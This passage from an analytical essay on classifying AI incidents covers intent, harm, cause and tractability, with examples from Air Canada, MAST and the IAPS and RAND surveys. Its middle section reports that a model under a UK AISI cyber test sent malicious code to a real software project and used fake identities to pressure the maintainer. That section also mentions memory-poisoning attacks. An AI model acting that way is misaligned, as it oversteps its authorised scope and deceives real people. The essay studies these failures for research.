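The repository also records intent as a separate facet, so a careful user can search both domains and collect the falsehoods from each. This doesn't help when people use the domain list alone, as in the Delphi study, where experts rated the 24 subdomains. False information ranked fifth by mean severity. Its definition covers only inadvertent falsehoods, but the study's severity scale mentioned election interference and misinformation campaigns, which are usually deliberate. Some experts may therefore have been thinking of propaganda when they rated it.

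The study by Saeri and colleagues has a similar problem with weapons. They concede in a footnote that an AI helping to make a bioweapon "plausibly belongs in both" the weapons and cyberattacks category and the dangerous capabilities category. Only the first requires a person to use AI as a weapon.

Both categories were among the study's top five, with almost the same estimated chance of catastrophe, and fear of the same bioweapon may have raised both estimates. A funder who divided a budget equally among the five could pay for bioweapon prevention twice. The overlap could have had the opposite effect when experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Those worried about bioweapons might have split their votes between the two categories, making each look less worrying than a single combined category.

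### Ten invented incidents

A small invented example shows how a mixed list can reverse a decision. Suppose a regulator has records of ten incidents:

| | Privacy loss | False information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Accidental | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The regulator can afford only one of two programmes. It can police users' accounts more closely, which might prevent deliberate incidents, or limit how much personal data companies keep, which might prevent privacy losses. We assume that either programme would prevent half of the incidents it applies to.

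If the regulator's annotators use a mixed list and put every deliberate incident under "malicious use", they will report five cases of malicious use, three of privacy loss and two of false information. Policing accounts seems likely to prevent 2.5 incidents and limiting data only 1.5, so the regulator chooses policing.

If the annotators record intent and harm separately, they will report five deliberate incidents and seven privacy losses. Limiting data now seems likely to prevent 3.5 incidents, so the regulator chooses that instead. The incidents are the same, but the mixed list counted four of the seven privacy losses only as "malicious use".

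Another team of annotators might use the mixed list but classify incidents by harm whenever they can. They would report seven privacy losses, three cases of false information and no malicious use. A rule such as "deliberate incidents always count as malicious use" would make the two teams agree, but both would then report a misleading total of three privacy losses.

Letting annotators choose several categories for one incident would restore the missing privacy losses. But an incident without the "malicious use" label might be an accident or one whose intent nobody considered. A separate column for intent, with an "unknown" option, would avoid this ambiguity.

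The full table also lets the regulator test its assumptions. Thieves may find ways around data limits, so suppose the limits would prevent half of the accidental privacy losses but only a quarter of the deliberate ones. The limits would then prevent 2.5 incidents, the same number as policing accounts would. The regulator couldn't calculate this from the mixed list's totals.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

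In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could attack computer networks. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off their developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, according to its *Incident Report*.

In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. It then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. A human reviewer caught it, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

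Even the actor is open to dispute. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs and attributed 17 of them to Mythos 5. Those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) likewise describes them as the model's actions. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". An annotator could reasonably name the model as the actor because it chose the target, or AISI because it set the test conditions.

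Intent is harder to judge. Neither AISI nor Anthropic wanted an attack on a real project, so the dispute is about the model's intent. The model described the people it was targeting as simulated, but in August AISI could not tell how far the model believed this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, investigated this by recreating the moment just before the attack, without internet access. They edited the summary the model relied on to remember its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

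After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, if asked directly, that the attack would do harm and was outside the test's scope. But when the researchers let it continue its task with all 16 additions, it kept attacking in all 25 trials. After they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". The model gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, such as the presence of a file meant for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue.

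MIT defines "intentional" as an expected outcome from pursuing a goal, which leaves the classification of this case unclear. The model expected to attack the maintainer, since that was its plan. Whether an annotator concludes that it also expected to harm a real person depends on whether they rely on its answers to direct questions or on what it wrote while attacking. The answers come from later simulations, so they are only indirect evidence about the original run. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", a much harsher description than "mistake".

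*Harm* is ambiguous even though the attack failed, because an annotator could record either no harm or a near miss. AISI acknowledges that some of the models' actions had limited real-world effects, and that in several cases only human vigilance prevented worse. Grading what might have happened would also require guessing how many people would have installed the malicious code.

The cause is disputed as well. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters. AISI adds that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and that in some runs faulty instructions made the task seem impossible without going out of bounds. But the model sometimes misbehaved even when it had the instructions it needed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blames similar incidents on both poor operational security and problems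 with its models' alignment.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 in none. The test conditions therefore can't fully explain the behavior. But GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tools' results were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real environment.

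The newer Anthropic models often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 rarely did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have helped improve the newer models' behaviour, while AISI can't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised a test. If Anthropic is right, the problem may already be shrinking.

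These disputes affect how urgent the case looks:

| Scheme | Possible category | Reason | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT domains | Weapons and cyberattacks | The model tried to plant malicious code | In the Delphi study, joint first for mean severity and first for concern |
| MIT domains | AI pursuing its own goals against human goals | It went beyond what its users wanted | Outside the study's five most severe risks |
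| Shah and colleagues' four areas | Misalignment | It knew the maintainer was real | A main target of their safety plan |
| Shah and colleagues' four areas | Mistake | It believed the maintainer was simulated | Left to ordinary safety engineering |
| Severity scale, actual harm only | Negligible | The attack failed | Lowest |

The first row shows most clearly the problem with mixing intent and outcome in one category. The model attempted a cyberattack, but MIT lists cyberattacks under malicious actors, a domain for intentional misuse by "bad actors", and the institute was not a bad actor. An annotator who goes by what the model did will probably choose cyberattacks, but one who applies the domain's definition strictly will not.

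Separate facets would keep each of these disputes from affecting the others, though they would not resolve any of them. Two annotators could disagree about whether Mythos 5 knew the maintainer was real and still both record an attempted cyberattack, a near miss and an open internet connection, so a count of attempted cyberattacks would include the case either way.

### How often annotators agree

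Sidhu and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies partly because its founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. There is little evidence on how often this happens. In the MIT tracker's small pilot, two reviewers reached only fair agreement on severity, and a single reviewer coded each risk in MIT's repository.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the largest test in this area, grouped about 265,000 news reports, mostly English and Chinese, into 54,386 AI incidents. Two experts independently labelled 2,285 incidents using MIT's causal and domain categories and the EU AI Act's four risk levels, and a third settled disagreements. The first two experts' agreement was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, which researchers usually call "substantial". Cohen's kappa is closely related to the measure used in the tracker's pilot.

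The agreement figure is probably a little too high, because the experts were reviewing labels suggested by a language model. Two experts who both accept a doubtful suggestion will agree without much thought. Zhang and colleagues also give only one figure for all the labels, so it doesn't show whether the experts found intent harder to judge than the type of harm.

On test incidents, the model that later labelled the whole collection matched the experts' final labels 94% of the time for timing, 80% for the responsible entity, 78% for intent, and only 54% for the EU's risk level. If its 22% error rate for intent held throughout the collection, about 12,000 incidents would have the wrong intent label. The model worked from summaries of five news reports per incident, which may not have made anyone's intent clear. Human annotators working from the same reports would face the same difficulty.

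### How outcomes affect judgements of intent

Separate columns work best if annotators can judge intent without being influenced by the harm. Experiments in psychology suggest that this is difficult.

For *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a company chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make money. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment. Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally, although his attitude was identical.

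Knobe found a similar gap in a second experiment, with 42 more people and a story about an army officer who orders soldiers to a hilltop. The officer doesn't care that the move will put them in the line of fire or, in the other version, take them out of it. In the harmful version, 77% considered the effect intentional, compared with 30% in the helpful one. Across both experiments, people who assigned more praise or blame were also more likely to consider the effect intentional.

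Researchers disagree about whether this is a bias. Knobe thinks moral judgement may be part of what people ordinarily mean by "intentionally", while others think the wish to blame someone distorts their answers. Either explanation is a problem for a taxonomy that tries to keep intent separate from harm. MIT's definition should help, because the chairman expected the side effect in both stories, so both side effects would count as intentional. But it works only if annotators apply the definition rather than the everyday meaning of the word.

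Outcomes also affect how people judge the quality of a decision. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which students evaluated other people's medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a surgeon decided on a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated decisions more highly when they turned out well, even though the students had all the information that the decision-maker had. The students who were asked thought outcomes should not affect their ratings, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway.

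Experts also let the outcome affect how they judge conduct. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which patients were harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary.

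A bad outcome is sometimes fair evidence of a bad decision, because it can reveal a danger that a sensible person would have noticed. In these experiments, however, the reviewers read the same facts about the decision, and only the outcome differed.

If the maintainer had accepted Mythos 5's code and thousands of people had installed it, annotators would probably have been more willing to call the attack intentional and the institute careless, even though the model's reasoning and the institute's precautions up to that point would have been the same.

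A database could reduce this effect by having one annotator judge only intent and cause, from an account that stops before the outcome, while another grades the harm. This would cost more, and somebody would have to rewrite news reports that put the harm in the headline. A cheaper first step would be to repeat the anaesthetists' experiment with a few dozen AI incidents and measure how much knowing the outcome changes annotators' judgments.

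### When a mixed list is good enough

Mixed lists are popular partly because they are easy to read. Someone worried about fraud can look up "fraud" without first working out that it is a deliberate act that causes financial loss. Separate facets can produce an unwieldy number of combinations. MIT's three causal facets have three options each, which gives 27 combinations, or 648 when multiplied by its 24 subdomains. The repository's 1,725 risks would average fewer than three per combination, so the full table would be too detailed for a minister who wanted an overview.

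Mixed lists also resemble how institutions divide their work. Police investigate people who mean harm, data protection authorities handle privacy, and engineers fix malfunctions. People can use a list with those three headings to send most new cases to a suitable office, even though the headings describe an intent, a harm and a cause.

This is a good defence when the list is meant to direct cases or arrange the chapters of a report. The defence is also stronger if few cases fit two headings, or if the rules allow an office to pass a case on. The stalker's case could go to the police first and then to the data protection authority, and the order would leave nobody worse off.

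The defence is weaker for cases that need several offices at once. If AISI had filed its incident only as a security failure, it might have restricted internet access and never investigated why Mythos 5 attacked a real person. AISI worked on both (AISI, 2026).

A list that mixes intent with outcome fails when people use its totals to rank problems or divide a budget, as the invented regulator did. An organisation can avoid this by having annotators record intent and harm separately, then using a published rule to produce the short list from those records. Readers would still see a heading for malicious use, and anyone deciding how much to spend on privacy could count all seven cases.

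## Does sorting failures by their causes point to remedies?

The regulator with ten incidents knows that seven were privacy losses, but to prevent more it also needs to know how they happened. If a company left a database open to the internet, an engineer might close it in an afternoon. That fix would not stop a model from repeating personal details from its training data. Sorting failures by causal mechanism separates these two cases and groups each with others that may need the same repair.

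Sorting failures by cause helps only if annotators can find the causes and failures with the same cause respond to the same remedy. Public reports often don't contain enough detail to establish a cause. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether a cause predicts a remedy, and the results are mixed.

### Coding an incident with Goals, Methods and Failures

In Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), annotators start with the system's goal, which outsiders usually know, and use similar past incidents to help label its technology and technical failures. Pittaras and McGregor also have them link each label to a passage in a news report and explain their reasoning in comments. Annotators mark a label "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does.

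Air Canada's chatbot is a good test case. In 2022 it told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the airline's bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow this, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to refund the difference. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) puts the refund at only US$482, but Air Canada also suspended the chatbot.

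An annotator might code the case like this, using labels from the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page:

| Part of GMF | Label | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chatbot | Known | The customer used it to ask about fares |
| Technology | Transformer | Potential | Many chatbots use this kind of neural network |
| Technology | Conditional Logic | Potential | Many customer-service bots follow written rules |
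| Technical failure | Misinformation Generation Hazard | Known | It described the refund policy wrongly |
| Technical failure | Generalization Failure | Potential | It may have handled an unusual question badly |

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so both technology labels are guesses, and the remedy depends on which is right. If a language model made up the policy, the airline could have it answer from the official text. If the chatbot followed a script, somebody probably wrote the rule down wrongly or forgot to update it, and buying a better model would waste money. An outsider can be sure of only one failure label, and it fits both explanations because it describes the chatbot's answer more than the reason for it.

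The correct policy was on another page of the airline's website, so part of the cause was that nobody made sure the two agreed. The AI Incident Database describes GMF as covering "technological and process factors", but GMF's failure labels are technical, and none of the common ones fits this lapse.

Other labels are too broad to suggest a repair. The most common "known" failure on the GMF page is Generalization Failure, with 68 incidents. The label means roughly that a system did badly in situations unlike those it learned from, so it could cover both a car that misses a pedestrian at night and a face recognition system that fails on older people. Pittaras and McGregor chose general categories so that each would apply to many incidents.

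Looking up earlier incidents can also spread mistakes. If annotators guess that one airline's chatbot used a transformer, their label makes the same guess about the next airline's chatbot look better supported. The "potential" marks limit this problem, as long as annotators check them before relying on an old label.

### Taxonomies built from agents' logs

Researchers who study AI agents can often read a trace, a step-by-step record of what an agent did, which gives them much better evidence than a news report provides. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in systems where several agents work together, came from such traces. It has 14 failure modes in three groups. In one mode, an agent ignores what another agent told it, and in another, an agent fails to ask for clarification.

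Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces with MAST and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Zhang and colleagues' experts reached 0.74 on incidents from the news, but they were applying different categories. With only 15 traces for 14 failure modes, some modes may hardly have come up. MAST's developers tried two remedies, defining the agents' roles more clearly and coordinating the agents better, and concluded that the failures needed more complex solutions.

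MAST counts a run as a failure if the agents don't achieve their task. A team of agents that carried out a fraud would therefore count as a success under MAST but a failure in an incident database.

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes a less formal method. The company's AI red team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find their weaknesses, listed the failures it had found in agents. Other Microsoft teams then refined the list, and the red team interviewed outside practitioners to improve it. The announcement doesn't give the number of cases or any measure of agreement between annotators, so it is hard to tell whether another company would sort the same failures the same way.

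Microsoft first divides failures into security failures, such as a loss of confidential data, and safety failures, which often harm users or society. It then separates failures that are new to agents from those already familiar from other AI systems. Causes appear only in the individual entries, such as "memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants false instructions in an agent's memory. Microsoft suggests mitigations for these entries. For memory poisoning, one is to require outside approval before an agent stores anything. That is specific enough for an engineer to act on, but the announcement includes no test of how many failures it prevents.

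### Does the label predict the remedy?

Jin, Du and colleagues ran the most direct test so far in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026). They gave four models 1,872 tasks from nine benchmarks, including answering questions, writing code and editing spreadsheets. They could change the model itself, its "skill" (written instructions for a type of task) or its "harness" (the software that gives the model tools, passes on error messages and lets it try again). They also varied the time and token budgets, for a total of nearly 900,000 runs.

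For each failed run, Jin and colleagues recorded a cause. They decided which change ought to fix each type of cause before looking at any results, then compared that change with the others on the same failures:

| Cause of the failure | Predicted remedy | Advantage over the average of the other remedies, in percentage points (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, such as a missing fact or poor reasoning | Stronger model | 64.5 (58.7 to 70.2) |
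| Execution, such as an error while using a tool | Richer harness | 9.6 (4.8 to 13.9) |
| Procedure, such as a skipped check | Skill | 3.8 (−5.7 to 14.5) |

The capability result is large but not very surprising, since an agent that doesn't know a fact will rarely learn it by trying again. For procedural failures, where an agent skips a step, written instructions were not clearly better than the alternatives, even though they seem the obvious remedy. A taxonomy that paired each cause with its obvious remedy would therefore have been wrong, or at least unproven, for one cause in three.

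A stronger model also fixed the most runs whatever the cause, though Jin and colleagues point out that this replaces the agent rather than repairing it. The label is more useful to a developer who must keep the same model. With the same model, a richer harness fixed 33.5% of execution failures, compared with 18.4% for the next best option. But in 59.7% of comparisons, no single change they tried led to success.

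Some failures were much easier to fix than others with the same remedy because they left a visible error. On SQuAD, a reading test, a richer harness rescued 76.9% of a small model's failures that had produced an error signal and only 1.3% of those that had not. Nearly all of these rescues corrected the format of an answer. On spreadsheets the difference was much smaller, 21.5% against 17.4%. The clinic's overdose would probably produce no error signal, because "5 mg" is an ordinary dose and nothing would prompt the system to look at the doctor's note again.

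Jin and colleagues also tried choosing a remedy separately for each task, including by switching to a stronger option when there were signs of failure. This was no better than using one simple setup throughout. But running the models on 20 labelled tasks from a benchmark, then using whichever did better for the rest, gave higher performance at lower cost than always using the stronger model. A small trial of the possible remedies can therefore be more useful than a careful diagnosis of each failure, at least where trials are quick and each task has a known answer.

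### What organisations did after 6,893 news reports

Researchers can't rerun a real accident with a different remedy. Popchanovska and colleagues instead studied how people responded to AI incidents, using 9,705 news articles from three incident databases. A language model found mitigation actions in 6,893 of the articles and labeled each of those with up to five types of action.

They began with an existing MIT taxonomy of mitigations, which grouped 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into 23 types. The language model assigned 23,994 labels in all, and about 40% of them belonged to nine new types that Popchanovska and colleagues had to add. Two of these, investigating incidents and training or supporting people, fitted into MIT's existing categories. The rest needed four new ones:

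- correcting or restricting a system, for example by removing a feature or pausing its release
- legal and regulatory action, such as lawsuits, investigations and fines
- financial and market measures, such as compensation or a ban on buying a product
- avoidance and denial, in which an organisation rejects responsibility or disputes that there was any harm

These additions show how much a list of recommended measures can leave out. Published frameworks mostly describe what a careful organisation should do, while the news also covers what organisations do when someone sues them. Denial isn't a remedy because, as Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge, it aims to limit liability instead of reducing harm. Air Canada tried something similar when it argued, in effect, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A total for "mitigation actions" that includes such cases will overstate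 how much organisations did to prevent the next failure.

Even a sincere response may not have worked. One of the articles was headlined with a complaint that the YouTube Kids app was "STILL" showing disturbing videos. The language model extracted nine actions from that article, including an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and the end of advertising on more than 3.5 million videos. Some of these may have helped a great deal, but we can't tell from the article how many disturbing videos children would have seen without them.

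To find out whether a measure prevents a failure from happening again, researchers would have to follow similar systems with and without the measure and count how often the failure recurs. Even this could mislead them, because companies probably take their strongest measures after their worst failures. A strong measure might then look useless because the systems that needed it were more dangerous to begin with.

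News coverage is also a poor guide to how common each response is, because a lawsuit is more newsworthy than a quiet software update. Popchanovska and colleagues call their taxonomy "primarily descriptive". It is a good source of remedies to test, but how often a remedy is used is not evidence that it works.

### Should cause come first?

The best reason to sort failures by cause first is that a repair has to address the cause. A severity ranking can group two failures together because both killed someone, but an engineer has to know what went wrong to prevent another death. Separate failures can also share a cause, as Anthropic's four break-ins during security tests did.

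The most immediate problem with sorting by cause is missing information. In GMF's first batch, just over half the labels were only "potential", so sorting by cause first would have meant placing many incidents by guesswork. Severity is often easier to establish early, because reporters are more likely to mention an injury than a software fault.

Better reporting could reduce this problem. According to Sidhu and colleagues, under the European Commission's draft template companies give a likely cause at first and the root cause in a final report. The OECD's template covers more from the start, including whether the AI was a direct cause or only a contributing factor, and whether people relied on it too much. Sidhu and colleagues also describe a framework that specifies which activity logs are needed to investigate an agent. A database could therefore publish an incident with its cause marked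 "unknown" and add the cause later, but this is difficult if the cause determines the incident's category.

### Categories that go out of date

Categories of causes based on specific technologies can quickly become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a technology-based taxonomy from before transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, would now put most incidents under "other". GMF's labels are already dated. Four of its five most common "known" technologies, including face detection and visual object detection, mainly process images, while "Transformer" appears near the top only among the "potential" ones.

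Microsoft had to revise its taxonomy after little more than a year. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories, including one for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The company describes the original as largely forward-looking and reports that a year of testing confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others. It also found that the original category "agent compromise" did not clearly separate how an attacker takes over an agent from what the attacker wants it to do.

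A change in how people design systems can make failure categories obsolete. MAST is based on agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep private information, and finds that three of MAST's failure modes, including loss of the conversation history, do not occur there. These systems also fail in ways that MAST does not cover, such as when one agent never discovers what another can do.

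One reply is to let the categories change. GMF lets annotators add new labels. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) goes further and generates detailed categories from each system's traces, while keeping three broad groups fixed. These groups sort failures by whether the remedy belongs in the software around the agents, in an agent's role, or in the knowledge the agent needs for the task.

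This keeps the detailed categories current, but two companies that use different ones can compare their failures only by the three groups. To assign a failure to a group, annotators must also be able to tell where the remedy belongs. Jin and colleagues' result for procedural failures suggests that annotators should treat such a label as a prediction and test it.

### Several causes, and causes outside the machine

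GMF's annotators found nearly four technical causes per incident on average, so a list that files each incident under one cause needs a rule for choosing among them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests choosing the earliest failure that materially changed the path to success. If a coding agent plans to edit the wrong part of a program and then makes four visible mistakes there, annotators should label the planning error. This rule stops them from counting one problem four times. The book supports the rule with practical experience, not a controlled test showing that it improves agents.

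The earliest cause isn't always the best one to fix. In the clinic's case, the rule would select the misread decimal point, even though the missing dose limit would be easier to fix. It would be safer to record every cause separately and use the rule only when somebody needs a single label.

Organisational causes are particularly easy to leave out because they may not appear in either traces or news reports. An engineer who read only the Uber car's software logs might learn that its emergency brake was off, but not that the team was anxious to impress a new chief executive. GMF's first annotators were machine learning specialists. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add experts from other fields because safe design also depends on how organisations work.

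Some later work includes these causes. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) builds a taxonomy from 202 privacy and ethical incidents and records who was responsible alongside the causes and effects. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to keep records of who approved a system, which safeguards they documented and what they changed after release. Investigators would have some evidence of organisational causes, although a company might be reluctant to hand over documents showing it ignored a warning.

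A taxonomy of technical causes is least helpful when the technology worked, as in the voice-cloning fraud. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks developers describe in their models' documentation with researchers' lists and with 869 real incidents. The technical problems developers emphasised, such as bias and the limits of their models, accounted for over half of the recorded harms. But both developers and researchers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common and depend on how people use a system.

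Even a complete set of causes doesn't show which to work on first. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than 1,200 incidents into 29 groups of technical weaknesses, then had to add a separate score to rank them. The score starts with likelihood and impact and adjusts for factors such as legal obligations and where the system operates, but not for the cost of a repair. A company could use the score to conclude that its chatbot's false answers are a bigger risk than its outdated product recommendations, and still not know which it could afford to fix this year.

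## Can failures be ordered by how tractable they are to prevent?

A company that can afford to repair only some of its chatbot's faults needs to know what each repair would cost and how much harm it would prevent. This is harder to record than severity or cause, because a failure's tractability depends on the remedy. An annotator who labelled the clinic's overdose "tractable" would have to specify whether the remedy was a dose limit or a better model.

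The label would also have to specify a budget, a deadline and an actor. The clinic might have to ask its software supplier for a dose limit and wait, whereas the supplier could add one for all its customers at once. How tractable it is to secure an AI model also depends on the actor. According to *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, by the research organisation RAND, proven technology is already enough to build data centres that run models very securely. But these centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An army may be able to accept those limits, but a company with millions of online customers probably can't.

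### Harm avoided per dollar

To compare remedies, a funder can divide the harm that each would prevent by its cost:

*Marginal value = (expected harm without the remedy − expected harm with it) ÷ cost of the remedy*

Expected harm is the likelihood of a failure multiplied by its severity. "Marginal" means that the formula applies to the next sum of money spent, not to the total cost of solving the problem.

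Suppose misread prescriptions will kill 20 people over the next five years, and dose limits costing $500,000 would prevent 16 of those deaths. Over the same period, there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted attack will kill a million people. A $10 million research programme would make the attack slightly less likely, and the right choice depends on how slightly:

| Remedy | Deaths avoided on average | Cost | Deaths avoided per $1 million |
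|---|---|---|---|
| Dose limits | 16 | $0.5 million | 32 |
| Research that lowers the chance of an attack to 0.99% | 100 | $10 million | 10 |
| Research that lowers the chance of an attack to 0.9% | 1,000 | $10 million | 100 |

The moderate failure should come first if the research lowers the chance only to 0.99%, but the catastrophe should come first if it lowers the chance to 0.9%. The two remedies are equally good at 0.968%, and nobody can predict the effect of a research programme that precisely. The funder can still use the formula to identify which number to ask experts about.

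The order can also change once somebody acts on it. After the pharmacies install dose limits, only four of the expected deaths remain. A second $500,000 remedy that prevented 80% of those would avoid about 6 deaths per $1 million, fewer than even the weaker version of the research programme would.

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, uses a similar calculation to compare global problems. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* considers a problem's scale, neglectedness and solvability, and how well it suits the person choosing. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines solvability as the share of a problem we could expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. Doubling them might reduce the damage from an easy problem by 10% to 100%, but solve only another 1% of a hard one. Neglectedness is the percentage that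 one more person or dollar would add to existing resources.

Measuring tractability per doubling of the workforce instead of per added person can reverse a ranking. For example, 50 people might work on one problem and 5,000 on another that is equally harmful. Doubling the number of people would solve 1% of the first problem and 10% of the second. The second is ten times as tractable per doubling, but each added person would solve about 0.02% of the first and only 0.002% of the second. Anyone who ranks failures by tractability therefore has to say which measure they are using.

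The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that the 80,000 Hours framework gives neglectedness too much weight. Some caution is reasonable, since a field may have few people in it because earlier researchers tried and found nothing useful to do. A funder would want to know why a field has so few people before treating that as a reason to fund it.

### The IAPS survey

The most detailed ratings of tractability in AI safety come from *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *Expert Survey* covered 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, grouped into 20 categories. It invited 515 researchers, mostly people who had published in those areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Roughly half were academics. Respondents chose the categories they knew about and rated the areas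 within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area:

- **Importance.** Solving the area's core challenges, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
- **Tractability.** An extra investment of about $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

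O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, a step with statistical problems of its own. They left out any area with fewer than three ratings for either question, which reduced the list to 76. These are some of the results, with ranks calculated from their full table:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank by promise |
|---|---|---|---|
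| Forecasting the abilities of larger models | 5.00 (joint 1st) | 4.25 (joint 2nd) | 1st |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (joint 5th) | 4.33 (1st) | 2nd |
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (joint 3rd) | 4.25 (joint 2nd) | 3rd |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 (joint 1st) | 3.50 (joint 38th) | Joint 12th |
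| Confidential computing | 4.57 (joint 7th) | 3.43 (joint 46th) | 23rd |
| Supply chain security | 4.57 (joint 7th) | 3.00 (joint 63rd) | Joint 40th |
| Access control | 4.75 (joint 3rd) | 2.75 (joint 71st) | 44th |
| Letting models look up information during early training | 2.60 (73rd) | 3.75 (joint 25th) | Joint 65th |

Access control restricts who and what can reach a model's weights, for example by requiring several people to approve each request. Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep the weights hidden even while the model runs.

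Access control and the evaluation of deception rank equally on importance alone, but access control falls to 44th place when tractability is also counted. Respondents evidently thought that $10 million could pay for useful tests of deception but would do little to secure the companies that hold the most powerful models.

However, only four people rated each of these two areas. One unusual answer could not explain the 1.5-point gap in tractability, because changing a single rating from 1 to 5 would have raised the average for access control by only one point. But the two areas were in different categories, so different people may have rated them, and evaluation researchers may be more optimistic than security engineers. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own fields.

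Smaller differences mean very little. Among the five areas with the highest promise scores, only monitoring of AI agents had more than four ratings for either question. Forecasting came first partly because three people all gave it a 5 for importance. If one of them had given it a 4, forecasting would have dropped to third.

Twenty-nine areas have no rank because they received too few ratings, including everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the large number of machine learning academics in the survey may have tilted it towards topics popular in that field. A reader who doesn't find privacy in the ranking might wrongly assume that experts gave it a low score.

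Respondents were also rating research areas rather than failures. A good test for deception could show that a model lies to its developers, but someone would still have to stop it from lying or decide not to release it. Better access control would directly block some thefts. Ranking the two by promise therefore compares a way to find a problem with a way to prevent one.

The two statements also don't quite match, because importance is about solving an area's core challenges, while tractability requires only significant progress on them. If the first tenth of a problem were easy and the rest impossible, the problem could score highly on both importance and tractability, even though solving that tenth might prevent no harm.

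O'Brien and colleagues vary their recommendations by budget and don't advise everyone to ignore the areas that scored badly on tractability. For budgets under $10 million, they recommend independent tests of dangerous capabilities, better tools for overseeing AI, and environments for studying several agents together. For larger budgets, they recommend coordinated programmes lasting two to five years on security problems such as supply chains and confidential computing. They think governments are especially well placed to fund these programmes.

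### The field-wide security agenda

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, ranked importance and cost-effectiveness separately. The authors come from RAND, the AI security company Irregular and several other organisations. They started with five expert interviews and a list of 60 possible projects, which grew to 68. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated each project's importance. Seven others rated the effort it would take, including the difficulty of getting organisations to cooperate. Researchers then searched public sources for existing work on each project and calculated:

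*Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))*

The extra 1 stands for the proposed new project. The formula assumes that all the efforts share the benefit equally, so a project joining four existing ones gets a fifth of the credit.

These are eight of the projects:

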